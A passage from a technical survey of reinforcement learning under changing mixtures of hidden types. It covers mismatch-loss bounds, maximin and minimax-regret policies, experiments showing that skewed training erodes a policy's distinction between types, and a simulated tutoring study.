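The proof compares the two versions of the algorithm. At each step their beliefs differ by at most 2d on average, so they choose different actions with probability at most 2d. Over H steps, the probability that their histories ever differ is at most 2dH. Once they differ, the worse version can lose up to B at every step, or BH in all, so the expected loss is at most 2dH × BH = 2dBH².

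The theorem also covers other algorithms, with an extra factor that measures how strongly the choice of action reacts to a change in belief. For an algorithm that draws n samples from its belief, this factor is at most n. Some limit on how strongly the choice reacts is necessary. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that always takes one particular action if its starting belief gives that action any chance of being best, so a tiny change in the mixture can change everything it does. They extend the result to rewards without a fixed range, if extreme values are rare enough, and to tasks where actions change a hidden state.

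Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that the loss's dependence on the square of the horizon is unavoidable for this family. For some pairs of mixtures, the version of Thompson sampling with n samples per step loses about nH²d/2. These cases have far more actions than steps, so the agent cannot try every action and depends on its starting belief throughout. With few actions and a long horizon, experience eventually corrects any starting belief that gives the truth some probability. The researchers were interested in shorter tasks, such as recommending articles to a new visitor who may soon leave.

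A policy that is exactly optimal for its training mixture has a better bound. The price-posting seller, for instance, falls outside the theorem, because its choice flips at 50% low buyers and so no finite n limits its reaction. The earlier argument about D still applies. Over H steps, the total rewards of two policies against the same type differ by at most HB, so D lies between −HB and HB, and

$$\text{mismatch loss}\le 2HB\,d.$$

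The bound for the optimal policy grows in proportion to the horizon, while the bound for Thompson sampling grows with its square. With d = 0.01, B = 1 and 10 steps, the bounds are 0.2 for the optimal policy and 2 for Thompson sampling. At 50 steps they are 1 and 50, and the second is useless because no agent can lose more than 50. The two results are compatible because the proof of the smaller bound assumes that the deployed policy is optimal under the training mixture. Thompson sampling does not maximise expected total reward even when its starting belief is right, so another policy may beat it under that mixture, and the proof does not apply. A network trained to maximise return is closer to the optimal policy than to Thompson sampling, so the smaller bound is more relevant to it, with an allowance for imperfect training.

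A system that runs Thompson sampling on an estimated mixture needs much more data at longer horizons, because the bound on its loss grows with the square of the horizon. In the two families of mixtures that Simchowitz and colleagues analysed, the number of episodes needed to estimate the mixture to within a distance d grows as 1/d². If the horizon doubles, d must fall to a quarter of its previous value to keep the bound the same, which takes sixteen times as many episodes.

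### Training against the worst mixture

A developer who has no idea what the test mixture will be can prepare for the worst one. In the maximin game, the developer chooses a policy to make the return as high as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses a mixture to make it as low as possible:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_p\,J(\pi,p).$$

If the opponent chooses the mixture after the policy is fixed, it can do no better than to put all the weight on the type with which the policy earns least, because an average is never lower than its lowest component. A guarantee against every mixture is therefore the same as a guarantee against every single type.

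Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that it makes no difference whether the developer chooses the policy before or after an opponent chooses the mixture, if there are finitely many environments, states and actions and a fixed number of steps. In game theory terms, the game has a value. A policy that randomises is equivalent to a lottery over finitely many deterministic policies. The expected return is then linear in the lottery's probabilities and also linear in the mixture, which is the condition for the classical minimax theorem for two-player games with opposed interests. They left open whether the result carries over to continuous families of types.

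*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applied the theorem to an agent that has to work with unfamiliar teammates, with each combination of teammates as a type. The policy that solves the game achieves at least the game's value under every mixture of the training types, and no policy has a better worst case. A policy trained on one fixed mixture has no such guarantee under any other mixture.

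The seller's solution is to charge 1, which earns 1 from every buyer. No policy can guarantee more, because a low buyer never pays more than 1. The guarantee costs 0.2 per buyer under the original training mixture, where price 2 earns 1.2. The opponent can hold the seller to 1 with any mixture that contains at least 50% low buyers. At exactly 50%, price 2 ties with price 1, but it earns nothing if all the buyers are low. Training the best policy for a worst-case mixture is therefore not enough, because several policies may be best for that mixture and some of them may guarantee nothing.

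The solution may require randomisation. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) studied agents that face one of n possible environments without knowing which. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process whose state the agent cannot fully see.) They showed that at least one optimal policy is a lottery over at most n deterministic policies. The agent can draw one of these at the start and follow it to the end, but it must remember which one it drew. Without enough memory, it may be unable to reproduce the lottery because it cannot coordinate its random choices across steps.

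Finding the solution can be much harder than planning for a known environment. An efficient algorithm exists when the agent sees the whole state and knows its environment, but the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the agent does not know which of several environments it is in. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Even if a good worst-case policy exists, a training method may therefore not find it.

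### Return or regret

The maximin objective can be too pessimistic to be useful. If we add a buyer who will not pay anything, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so every policy is optimal under this objective, however bad its prices are for other buyers. Kleine Buening and colleagues preferred regret for this reason. The best possible return from such a buyer is also zero, so every policy has zero regret with that buyer, and adding the type does not affect the comparison.

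A minimax-regret policy, in the definition that *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses, is one whose largest regret in any of the possible environments is as small as possible. For the seller, this objective picks neither price:

| | Lowest return | Regret with a low buyer | Regret with a high buyer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
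| Price 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the seller posts price 1 with probability a, the regret is 1 − a with a low buyer and a with a high buyer. Moving a away from one half makes one of the two larger, so choosing the price with a fair coin minimizes the largest regret. If the operator replaced the random choice with a fixed price at deployment, the largest regret would go back to 1.

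*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives a similar answer for deciding who should get a treatment. The minimax-regret rule is deterministic when the data establish whether the treatment helps or harms, and otherwise randomises to balance the two possible mistakes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues, who credit the argument to Lattimore, proved that a policy's largest mismatch loss over all mixtures equals its largest per-type regret, so minimising one also minimises the other. The mismatch loss is convex, so it is greatest in a population made up of one type, where the best policy for the mixture is the best policy for that type. The fair coin's mismatch loss is therefore at most 0.5 however the buyers' proportions change. At 40% low buyers, the coin loses 0.1 and price 2 loses 0. At 70%, the coin loses 0.2 and price 2 loses 0.4. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax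 Regret* (2025) argues that minimising the largest regret is necessary for protection against all distribution shifts, and extends its analysis to tasks where the agent cannot see the full state.

Few operators need protection against all shifts. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggested limiting the opponent to mixtures consistent with some observed statistic. If the seller knows that between 30% and 60% of buyers will be low, the policy with the smallest worst-case mismatch loss posts price 2 two-thirds of the time and price 1 otherwise. Its loss is at most 0.13 in that range, while choosing between the two prices with a fair coin can lose 0.2.

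The drawback of regret is that computing it requires the best possible return against every type. In deep reinforcement learning this means training a separate policy for each type. If one of those policies is poor, the regret for its type comes out too small, and that type gets too little weight in training. Villin and colleagues argue that return is an acceptable objective if the agent's behaviour affects the score with every partner. This condition excludes the buyer who never pays, but the two objectives can still lead to different policies. The price affects the return from low buyers, so they meet the condition, yet the maximin solution still gives up half of what every high buyer would pay. Training for return can also concentrate on one difficult partner so much that the policy never learns what to do with the others, as Villin and colleagues saw in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

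### Types close to those in training

All of these guarantees concern mixtures of types that training included. Villin and colleagues extended them to new partners who behave much like known ones. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences between their action probabilities in each state and taking the state where the total is largest. Suppose that every partner in deployment is within a distance ε of some partner in training, that an episode lasts T steps, and that no single reward is larger than r. Then any policy's return with the new partner differs from its return with the nearby known partner by less than

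$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon T^2 r.$$

The square of T appears because a different early action can change the rest of the episode, and so the rewards in all remaining steps. The maximin policy's guaranteed return falls by at most this amount with the new partners. The minimax-regret policy's largest regret rises by at most twice this amount, because the best possible return with the new partner may also differ.

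With ε = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, the return can change by up to 0.5 out of 10 in an episode of 10 steps, and by up to 50 out of 100 in an episode of 100 steps. The actual change is often much smaller than the bound. Villin and colleagues tested partners within a distance of 0.5 in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with rewards of up to 5, where the bound is 11.25 points. The maximin policy's worst return was 3 with both the old and the new partners.

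Partners must behave similarly, and similar characteristics do not ensure that. A buyer who values the good at 0.99 has almost the same valuation as a low buyer. But at a price of 1, the low buyer always buys and the new buyer never does, so the distance between them is 2, the largest possible. That price guaranteed a return of 1 from every buyer in training, but it earns nothing from the new buyer.

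The guarantee covers the worst case, not the average. It restricts which partners may appear but not how many there are of each kind, so all of them could resemble the partner with whom the policy does worst. In the earlier team game, the original policy averaged 82 points in training and scored 10 with novices. If every new partner plays almost like a novice, the policy's average will be close to 10, even though each new partner closely resembles one from training.

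### What the proofs leave out

The bounds on mismatch loss assume that training found the best policy for the training mixture. If the policy falls short of the best by s, the bound on its mismatch loss grows by s. Even when s is small, the policy can have a weakness against a rare type that causes a large loss once that type is common, as with the two training runs that differed only in their play with novices.

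Training against an adversary adds another difficulty because the policy and the mixture change together. A common method alternates small steps that improve the policy with small steps that shift the mixture towards types where the policy has high regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues could guarantee that this method converges only for finitely many environments and for policies whose action probabilities can be adjusted separately for every possible history. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, which share parameters across histories. Even where it applies, the number of steps grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the required precision, so a tenfold improvement in precision could take a million times as many steps. The method may also converge to a point where no small change helps but a large one would.

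The proofs also assume that each type behaves the same way under every mixture. The opponent in the maximin game can change the share of high buyers but not their behaviour. Suppose that at 70% low buyers, half of the high buyers refuse to pay 2 because they expect a seller with so many low buyers to cut the price soon. Price 2 then earns 0.3 × ½ × 2 = 0.3 per buyer, and the raw drop is 0.9, which exceeds the total variation bound of 0.6. The extra 0.3 arises because the high buyers, who make up 30% of the population, now bring in an average of 1 each instead of 2. If the share who refuse also depends on the mixture, the return of price 2 is no longer linear in the mixture, and the seller cannot predict it by reweighting what buyers did in training.

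## Small experiments with two hidden types: how a policy stops telling types apart

A policy that starts with the wrong belief about a participant can correct it as evidence arrives, provided that its actions still depend on the evidence. Training on a mixture in which one type is much more common can weaken this dependence. The policy then acts much the same regardless of what it has learned about the participant, but its average return barely changes until the mixture changes. Tasks with only two hidden types are small enough for researchers to measure the dependence directly and track it through training.

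### Behavioural distance

Galozy measures the link with a simple test. The experimenter puts the policy through an opening that reveals one type, then shows it a fixed observation that contains no information about the type, and records the probability of each action. The experimenter then does the same with an opening that reveals the other type. The behavioural distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

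$$d(\pi)=\sum_a\bigl|\pi(a\mid o^*,h_0)-\pi(a\mid o^*,h_1)\bigr|,$$

where o* is the fixed observation and h₀ and h₁ are the contents of the policy's memory after the two openings. If an opening can leave the memory in several states, the experimenter averages the action probabilities over them. The distance runs from 0, when the policy ignores what it learned, to 2, when it never takes the same action after both openings.

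The seller who meets each buyer three times sees only that the buyer has come back on the second visit. It posts 2 if the buyer accepted that price on the first visit and 1 if the buyer refused, so the probability of each price changes by 1 and the distance is 2. A seller who posts 2 on every visit has a distance of 0.

Galozy proved that a small distance limits a policy's worst-case return when the two types require different actions at o*. Let x and y be the probabilities that the policy takes the right action with the first and second type, respectively. Assume that the return is at most V − Δ(1 − x) with the first type and at most V − Δ(1 − y) with the second, so that a wrong action reduces the return by at least Δ.

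With the second type, the policy takes the right action with probability y, which leaves at most 1 − y for the first type's action. Each set of action probabilities adds up to 1, so the increases between them equal the decreases, and no single action's probability can differ by more than d/2. It follows that x ≤ 1 − y + d/2, or x + y ≤ 1 + d/2. The smaller of x and y is therefore at most 1/2 + d/4, and

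$$\min_p J(\pi,p)\;\le\;V-\frac{\Delta}{2}\Bigl(1-\frac d2\Bigr).$$

Galozy's version has d where this one has d/2, because it allows a single action's probability to differ by the full distance d. That version is correct but weaker, and it rules out nothing once d reaches 1.

Suppose a right action earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the distance is 0.4. For at least one of the types, the policy can then be right at most 60% of the time. One policy with this distance is right 99% of the time with the common type and 21% with the rare one. It earns 0.91 on average when the common type makes up 90% of the mixture and 0.29 when it makes up 10%.

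A policy can have a large distance and still get a poor return. For example, a policy that gives each type the action meant for the other has a distance of 2 and a return of zero. A distance of 0 does not lower the return if the same action is best for both types.

### Three policies on a map

On Galozy's small map with two possible goals, one policy withstood the reversed mixture by giving up a little reward to check the hidden type. It has a distance of 2. The policy that always heads for the usual goal has a distance of 0. A third policy, built by majority vote, has a distance of 1. It sometimes checks the type but does not act consistently on the answer. Galozy ran the test over 300 episodes, without further training.

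The policy that ignores the type had scored well until the reversal. Galozy also blended it with the checking policy in varying proportions. The blends' behavioural distance roughly predicted their robustness to the reversal, but their returns at 90% predicted it poorly.

Some invented numbers show why. Let the right goal pay 1 and the check cost 0.15, and let the blend toss a fair coin between the two policies at the start of each episode:

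| | Distance | Return, common type at 90% | Return, common type at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the type | 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ignores the type | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Blend of the two | 1 | 0.875 | 0.475 |

At 90%, the policies' scores differ by at most 0.05, and the policy that will fail when the mix changes scores highest. Its failures with the rare type lower its average score by only 0.10, which is less than checking the type would. Ignoring the type is the best choice under this training mixture, so a learning algorithm that finds this policy is working correctly. The policy's mismatch loss at 10% is still 0.80, because it earns 0.10 there and a policy that always went to the other goal would earn 0.90.

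Blending can also remove the distinction even when both original policies make it. If one policy goes left after the first opening and right after the second, and the other does the reverse, each has a distance of 2. An equal blend goes left half the time after either opening, so its distance is 0. Galozy proved that a blend's distance is never larger than the weighted average of the originals' distances.

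### Skewed training after balanced training

In Galozy's training experiment, the first observation reveals the type, so the agent doesn't have to give up reward to check it. During a delay, the agent then has to match a series of random bits. It earns 0.1 for each match, and a mistake ends the episode with a penalty of 1. At the last step, the observation gives no hint of the type, and the agent has to take the action that matches the type it saw at the start. Since remembering the type doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the best policy tells the types apart under every mixture that contains both.

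The agents used recurrent memory and an actor-critic algorithm, which learns to predict returns and uses the predictions to judge its actions. They first trained with both types equally common until their distance exceeded 1.90. Training then continued with the common type at anything from 60% to 98%. These are the averages over 10 random seeds at the end, with a last column that converts the distance into a success rate with the rare type, assuming two actions and no errors with the common type:

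| Share of common type | Behavioural distance | Separation of memory states | Implied success with rare type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 | 2.81 | 97% |
| 80% | 1.91 | 2.71 | 96% |
| 90% | 1.85 | 2.58 | 93% |
| 95% | 1.74 | 2.44 | 87% |
| 96.5% | 1.52 | 2.13 | 76% |
| 98% | 1.37 | 2.05 | 68% |

The decline is gradual up to 95% and steep beyond it. Galozy reports that failure with the rare type starts at 95% and is most pronounced at 98%. Results also varied widely between seeds at 96.5%, with a reported spread of 0.449. Galozy labels this a standard error, but ten values between 0 and 2 cannot have a standard error that large, so it is probably a standard deviation. If so, some runs must have lost much more of the distinction between types than others.

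Return with the common type stayed near its best throughout. When the common type makes up 98% of the mixture, a fall in the rare type's success rate from 100% to 68% lowers the average success rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If the mixture is reversed, the same fall lowers the average by 31 points.

The behavioural distance and the separation between memory states fell together, so neither gave an earlier warning. Galozy reports that both declined before the return with the rare type did. Whether this lag appears may depend on how the policy picks its actions. If it samples them from its probabilities, success with the rare type falls as the distance falls. If it always takes the most probable action, success stays at 100% until the right action's probability drops below one half, when the distance has already fallen to about 1.

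The second stage of training also cut the reward for the right final action from 5 to 1 and added weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters slightly at each update. Neither change can explain the erosion alone, since the distance stayed at 1.94 when the common type made up 60%. But they may have contributed at 98%, where the rare type's signal was weak. With 32 episodes in each update, more than half of the updates at 98% contained no episodes with the rare type.

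Larger memories did not help. The final distances at 98% were 1.35, 1.42 and 1.27 with 32, 64 and 128 memory units, and the largest networks varied most. Their success with the rare type rose and fell during training, as if they kept losing and relearning the distinction between the types.

### How the common type's gradient erases the distinction

A network uses many of the same parameters whatever is in its memory. An update that makes the common type's action more likely after the common opening can therefore also make that action more likely after the rare opening. Galozy's theorem gives a condition under which this effect must dominate.

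Let δ be the rare type's share, so that training maximises (1 − δ)J₀ + δJ₁, where J₀ and J₁ are the returns with the common and rare types. The gradient of each return is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, in which the behavioural distance falls fastest. Suppose that the common type's gradient has a component of at least k > 0 along v, and that the rare type's gradient is no longer than L. In the worst case the rare gradient points directly against v, so the combined gradient's component along v is at least

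$$(1-\delta)k-\delta L,$$

which is positive whenever δ < k/(k + L). If k is 1 and L is 19, for example, a small training step reduces the distance whenever the rare type's share is below 5%.

The condition is sufficient for the distance to fall, but it may not hold. If the network handles the two types with separate parameters, the common type's gradient may leave the distance unchanged or even increase it. The result also applies only to a single small step. As the policy masters the common type, that type's gradient shrinks, so k and the threshold both approach zero. The distance can still fall when the condition fails, because the rare type's gradient rarely points directly against the change. In Galozy's runs at 98%, the combined gradient kept a positive component along v throughout the erosion, so training for reward was itself reducing the distance, apart from any effect of weight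 decay.

The rare type's pull also depends on how well the policy does with it. In a standard two-action policy, the pull towards a type's right action is proportional to the type's share times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that action. When the policy is right 99% of the time with both types, the pull is 0.0097 for a common type with a 98% share and 0.0002 for the rare type. As success with the rare type falls to 50%, its pull grows to 0.005, which could explain why the distance in Galozy's runs levelled off partway. Below 50% the pull weakens again, and at 1% it is back to 0.0002, so little pull remains to restore performance with the rare type once the policy has almost lost it.

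*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) describes the same trap among situations that the policy can see and meets equally often. Standard policy gradients give more weight to situations where the policy already succeeds, and each improvement there increases the weight further. More data does not remove this bias. A type can also dominate training for reasons other than frequency. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta et al., 2025) reports that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others without larger gains in performance. In the theorem's terms, k and L can differ greatly between types, so the share at which a type is lost will differ too.

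### Rare contexts in other small tasks

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) analysed an even simpler case, in which the policy sees which of two contexts it is in. In each context, the better action gives a reward of 0.6 and the other gives 0.4, but the better action differs between contexts. The policy has weights that respond to the context and biases that favour one action in both. When one context made up at least 70% of training, policies trained with weight decay strongly favoured the same action in both contexts. When it made up 60%, the policy's score hardly changed with the mix of contexts at test time.

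Without weight decay, the policy eventually learns the right action in both contexts, as long as the rarer one has a share above zero. But this can take a very long time. When the common context had an 80% share, the policy still favored that context's action in both contexts after 800,000 updates. A developer who stopped training then would see a collapse that more training would, in theory, have reversed.

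These policies failed at a much milder skew than Galozy's agents, which coped fairly well up to 95%. One likely reason is that Galozy's agents had already learned to tell the types apart, while these policies started from zero. With weight decay, training can settle on different solutions depending on where it starts, so a policy may keep a distinction at a skew where it would never have learned it.

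Larger networks trained from scratch show the same pattern. In one task from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents searched visible mazes for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. They learned to go to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had it elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% when a dish marked the cheese's usual place.

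Long training can make a model rely less or more on context, depending on the task. In the supervised experiments of *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks gradually shifted from using the context to using knowledge stored in their weights on an image-classification task, but shifted the other way on a curve-fitting task.

### From toy tasks to large models

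Galozy's agents were tiny and had no pretraining. The experiments show that skewed training can erode a policy's distinction between types without lowering the average return, but they don't show how much skew would make a large model lose that distinction. Research on large models confirms parts of this account and limits the scope of others.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, 2026) tracked success on individual prompts while language models trained on a fixed set of problems. On competition mathematics, a model with 8 billion parameters improved its success rate on each problem by an average of 28.2 points at its peak on that problem. It lost 17.5 of those points by the end of training, so its average score rose by only 10.7. Losses were especially large on problems it had rarely solved at the start. On a set of number puzzles, a smaller model stopped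 producing correct answers to problems it had once solved, which left the algorithm with no successes to learn from. Mixing earlier correct answers back into training raised its final accuracy from 31.8% to 58.6%. This is consistent with a type having less influence on training as the policy fails on it more often, but the problems were all equally common, so forgetting does not require a skewed mixture.

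A model can also start using its input less before its results get worse. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a language-model agent's reasoning could be matched to the input that prompted it. This measure fell well before task success did, while the usual measure of diversity in the reasoning stayed high. They traced the decline to a different cause from Galozy's. When every attempt at an input earned a similar reward, the training signal was weak, and penalties that did not depend on the input dominated the updates.

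The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from robots. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) trained large pretrained robot policies on one task after another, so the share of earlier tasks fell to zero, a more extreme skew than Galozy's 98%. Measured forgetting was only 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points on two benchmarks, and performance on earlier tasks improved on a third. Forgetting rose significantly when the policies were not pretrained, when training was not limited to a small set of added parameters, or when the policies did not learn by reinforcement from their own attempts. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that language models forget less under reinforcement learning than when they learn from supplied answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that a model learning from its own outputs stays closer to what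 it already does.

The robots' instructions named the task, however, so the policies did not have to infer it from earlier events and remember it. None of these large-model experiments varied the proportions of hidden types, so the effect of a skewed mixture on large pretrained policies remains unmeasured. A test like Galozy's is feasible for bigger agents. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) built agents that condense their experience into a summary. When the researchers swapped in a summary from another task, the agents' behaviour shifted towards that task. Repeating the swap before and after training on a skewed mixture would show whether the agents' response to the swapped summary had weakened.

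## Simulated populations: tutoring students and joining unfamiliar teams

A skewed training mixture can make a policy fail to recognize a rare type, as happened to Galozy's agents. It can also make a policy respond poorly to a participant even when it has good information about them. A tutoring program trained on a class with few weak students may detect that a student is behind and still wait to help, because most students in its training caught up by themselves. *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* compares these two failures in a simulated classroom called SimEdu by training the tutor's progress estimator and its decision policy on different classes.

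### The classroom and its tutor

Each simulated student has two hidden properties. Mastery C is the student's chance of answering a question correctly. Motivation, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the student gains from teaching. It may stay level, rise or fall over the course. A lecture or tutoring session closes part of the gap between the student's mastery and a target:

$$\Delta C=k\,(C_{\text{target}}-C),$$

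where k grows with motivation. Take two students who start at 0.2 with a target of 1. If k is 0.5, two sessions bring the student to 0.8. If k is 0.2, the student needs six sessions to get past 0.75.

Between lectures, the tutor can hold a tutoring session, teach study skills once, or give a short boost to motivation. Some versions can also probe, which means giving a quiz that reveals the student's mastery but teaches little or nothing. Every action uses some of the student's time. With the weights that the experimenters suggest for a course on one concept, and the value of free time they used in the experiments with hidden information, the return is

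$$0.4\,g+0.6\,[\text{pass}]+0.02\sum_n f_n.$$

Here g is the grade, [pass] is 1 if the student passes and 0 otherwise, and f_n is the share of the student's time that the tutor leaves free in step n. Scores can exceed 1 because free time is added even to a perfect grade.

The learned tutor is a DQN, so it chooses actions by their estimated values. It does not observe mastery or motivation. A separate state model estimates mastery and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after each piece of evidence. The state model learns from earlier students how mastery tends to change after each action.

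### Three classes

Strong students pass more than 90% of the time without help. Weak students almost never pass without help but almost always do with a lot of it. A typical class consists mostly of students in between, with smaller groups at both ends. The experimenters trained one tutor on this class and another on an even class of half strong and half weak students. They then tested both tutors on these two classes and on a hard class, in which three quarters of the students were weak. The table gives the average return, with the pass rate in brackets:

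| State model from | Policy from | Typical class | Even class | Hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 1.064 (96.4%) | 0.899 (71.4%) | 0.804 (58.2%) |
| Even | Even | 1.028 (99.9%) | 1.020 (99.5%) | 1.010 (99.0%) |
| Typical | Even | 1.029 (99.9%) | 1.016 (99.0%) | 1.009 (98.7%) |
| Even | Typical | 1.065 (96.3%) | 0.892 (70.4%) | 0.794 (56.7%) |

The tutor trained on the typical class scores 0.166 lower in the even class than in the typical class. The tutor trained on the even class scores 0.045 lower there than the typical-class tutor does in the typical class, so roughly 0.045 of the drop comes from the students being harder to teach. The remaining 0.121 is an estimate of the mismatch loss. In the hard class, the typical-class tutor scores 0.206 lower than the even-class tutor. The mismatch loss there could be larger, because nobody trained a DQN on the hard class, and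 one might outscore the even-class tutor.

Moving from the typical class to the even one is reweighting, even though the share of middling students falls to zero. A tutor moved from the even class to the typical one meets middling students, who were absent from its training. It handles them well, perhaps because the amount of help they need falls between what weaker and stronger students need.

### Returns for strong and weak students

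The experimenters did not report the DQN's returns for each type, but two of the classes contain only strong and weak students. A fixed policy's return is linear in the mixture, so two classes are enough to solve for two unknowns. If S is the return with strong students and W the return with weak ones, the first tutor satisfies

$$\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12 W=0.8988,\qquad \tfrac14 S+\tfrac34 W=0.8039,$$

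which gives S = 1.09 and W = 0.71. For the second tutor, the same calculation gives 1.04 and 1.00. These are derived figures, and they assume that strong and weak students are the same in both classes. The experimenters did measure two simple policies in classes of a single type, which gives a useful comparison:

| Policy | Strong students | Weak students |
|---|---|---|
| DQN from the typical class (derived) | 1.09 | 0.71 |
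| DQN from the even class (derived) | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Never helps (measured) | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| Tutors whenever time allows (measured) | 1.03 | 0.95 |

The first tutor behaves much like one that leaves students alone, except that it gives weak students some help. Its derived pass rate is 98% for strong students and 45% for weak ones. The second tutor's derived pass rates are 100.5% and 98.5%. A pass rate above 100% is impossible, so the measurements contain some sampling error, which the calculation magnifies. For a rule-based tutor that was also scored on each type separately, the derived returns differ from the measured ones by up to about 0.04. With weak students, the two DQN tutors' derived returns differ by 0.29, which is far too much to be an error of this kind. The difference of 0.05 with strong students is less certain.

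If these figures are right, the two tutors do equally well in a class of strong and weak students when about 15% are weak. When fewer are weak, the tutor that neglects weak students has the higher average return. In the class it was trained on, it scores 0.037 more than the tutor trained on the even class.

### Why the move to an easier class costs less

Unneeded help wastes a strong student's time, but missing help can make a weak student fail. Compared with no help, constant tutoring lowers the return by 0.09 with strong students and raises it by 0.46 with weak ones. When moved to a different class, a tutor trained on a hard class tends to help too much, and one trained on an easy class tends to help too little. Helping too little lowers the return about five times as much per student.

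This ratio follows from the value that the experimenters placed on free time. They varied that value in a version of the course where the tutor could see everything. At 0.02, constant tutoring scored 1.017 in the typical class and no help scored 0.994. At 0.05, constant tutoring scored 1.106 and no help scored 1.309, so a tutor that helps too much would score poorly in an easy class. The ranking also depends on what a school wants. In the typical class, 99.9% of students pass with the tutor trained on the even class, against 96.4% with the tutor trained on the typical class, so a school that cares mainly about passing would choose the tutor trained on a different class from its own.

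### Wrong estimates and wrong responses

In the even class, the tutor whose state model and policy both come from that class scores 1.020. Replacing its state model with the one from the typical class lowers the score by only 0.004, while replacing its policy lowers it by 0.128, to 0.892. The policy from the typical class scores slightly more, 0.899, with its own state model, so the state model from the even class does not make up for the wrong policy.

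The experiment is only weak evidence that wrong beliefs about the mixture do little harm. Before the course starts, each student takes a diagnostic quiz and assesses their own type. The state model uses the answer to select what it has learned about that type, so it depends little on how common each type is. A state model that had to infer the type from a few answers would depend more on the mixture, and swapping it might reduce performance more.

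The policy's action values also encode an implicit belief about student motivation. The DQN does not receive the answer to the diagnostic quiz, so it learns one value for each action at a given estimated mastery, averaged over the students who were at that level in training. Suppose a student's mastery is 0.2 with three sessions left. In the earlier example, the motivated student needs two sessions and the unmotivated one needs six. If most of the training students were motivated, waiting looks safe at that level even for an unmotivated student, and an accurate estimate of mastery does not correct the mistake. The experimenters observed that their DQNs tended to put off tutoring to collect the reward for free time first. Part of what the experiment counts as policy error may therefore be a wrong belief about the student's motivation.

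Wrong initial beliefs can cause lasting harm even when the agent soon corrects them. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tested an agent in 78 repeated two-player games in which each player had two actions. The agent had a list of ten possible types for the other player, always including the true one, and planned a few moves ahead using its current belief. It often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, but its starting belief still affected its payoffs over matches of 100 to 10,000 rounds because its first moves changed how the other player later behaved. Planning further ahead reduced this effect in some cases and increased it in others.

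An accurate starting belief was not always the best one, either. When Albrecht and colleagues drew the opponent's type at random, equal probabilities were the correct belief, but the agent got consistently higher payoffs across their tests when its belief was tilted towards the types that would benefit it most. An agent that planned perfectly to the end of the game could not, on average, gain from an inaccurate belief. Their agent looked only a few moves ahead, and optimism led it to try openings that could raise its payoffs later.

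In most deep reinforcement learning agents, one network both estimates and decides, so there is no separate state model to replace. What the network estimates can also depend on which decisions it has to make. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in Overcooked, a cooperative game about making soup. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve. Simple classifiers could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory most accurately when the agent had trained with varied partners and could choose which task the partner did. Accuracy was much lower when the agent could not choose the partner's task. If one response is nearly always right in the training mixture, an agent might likewise gain little from estimating types, although the Overcooked experiments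 did not vary the proportions of partner types.

### A fixed rule as a rival

SimEdu's rule-based tutor keeps tutoring until the student's estimated mastery passes a safety limit, for instance 85% when the pass mark is 75%. It also tries to raise motivation when it seems low, and probes when its mastery estimate is uncertain. With the typical class as its reference, it scores 1.059 in the typical class, 1.011 in the even class and 1.000 in the hard class, and at least 98.6% of students pass in each. The DQN trained on the typical class scores 0.006 higher than the rule-based tutor in that class but 0.196 lower in the hard class.

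The rule maintains its performance because it responds to each student and continues until that student is ready, rather than relying on an average of how earlier students fared. It also has the advantage of being able to probe, while the DQN's scores in the swap experiment are identical to those of a version without probes. A DQN trained on the even class, also without probes, scores slightly higher than the rule in the hard class, so a learned tutor can be just as steady if its training includes enough weak students.

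The fixed rule does best when both its components come from the class it is tested on, and swapping either one hurts its performance about as much as swapping both. It is unclear what changing the rule's training class involved, since a fixed rule has nothing to train. Differences of 0.02 or 0.04 between its scores are weak evidence about the mixture.

### Unstable training

The DQN's return rose and fell sharply between training rounds, even after its training loss had settled. The experimenters kept the best round, judged by average return, median return and pass rate combined. The scores in the tutor's own class match the earlier results used for that choice, so they are probably a little too high, and the raw drops too large. The swap results also list only one score for each combination, so they do not show how much scores vary between complete training runs.

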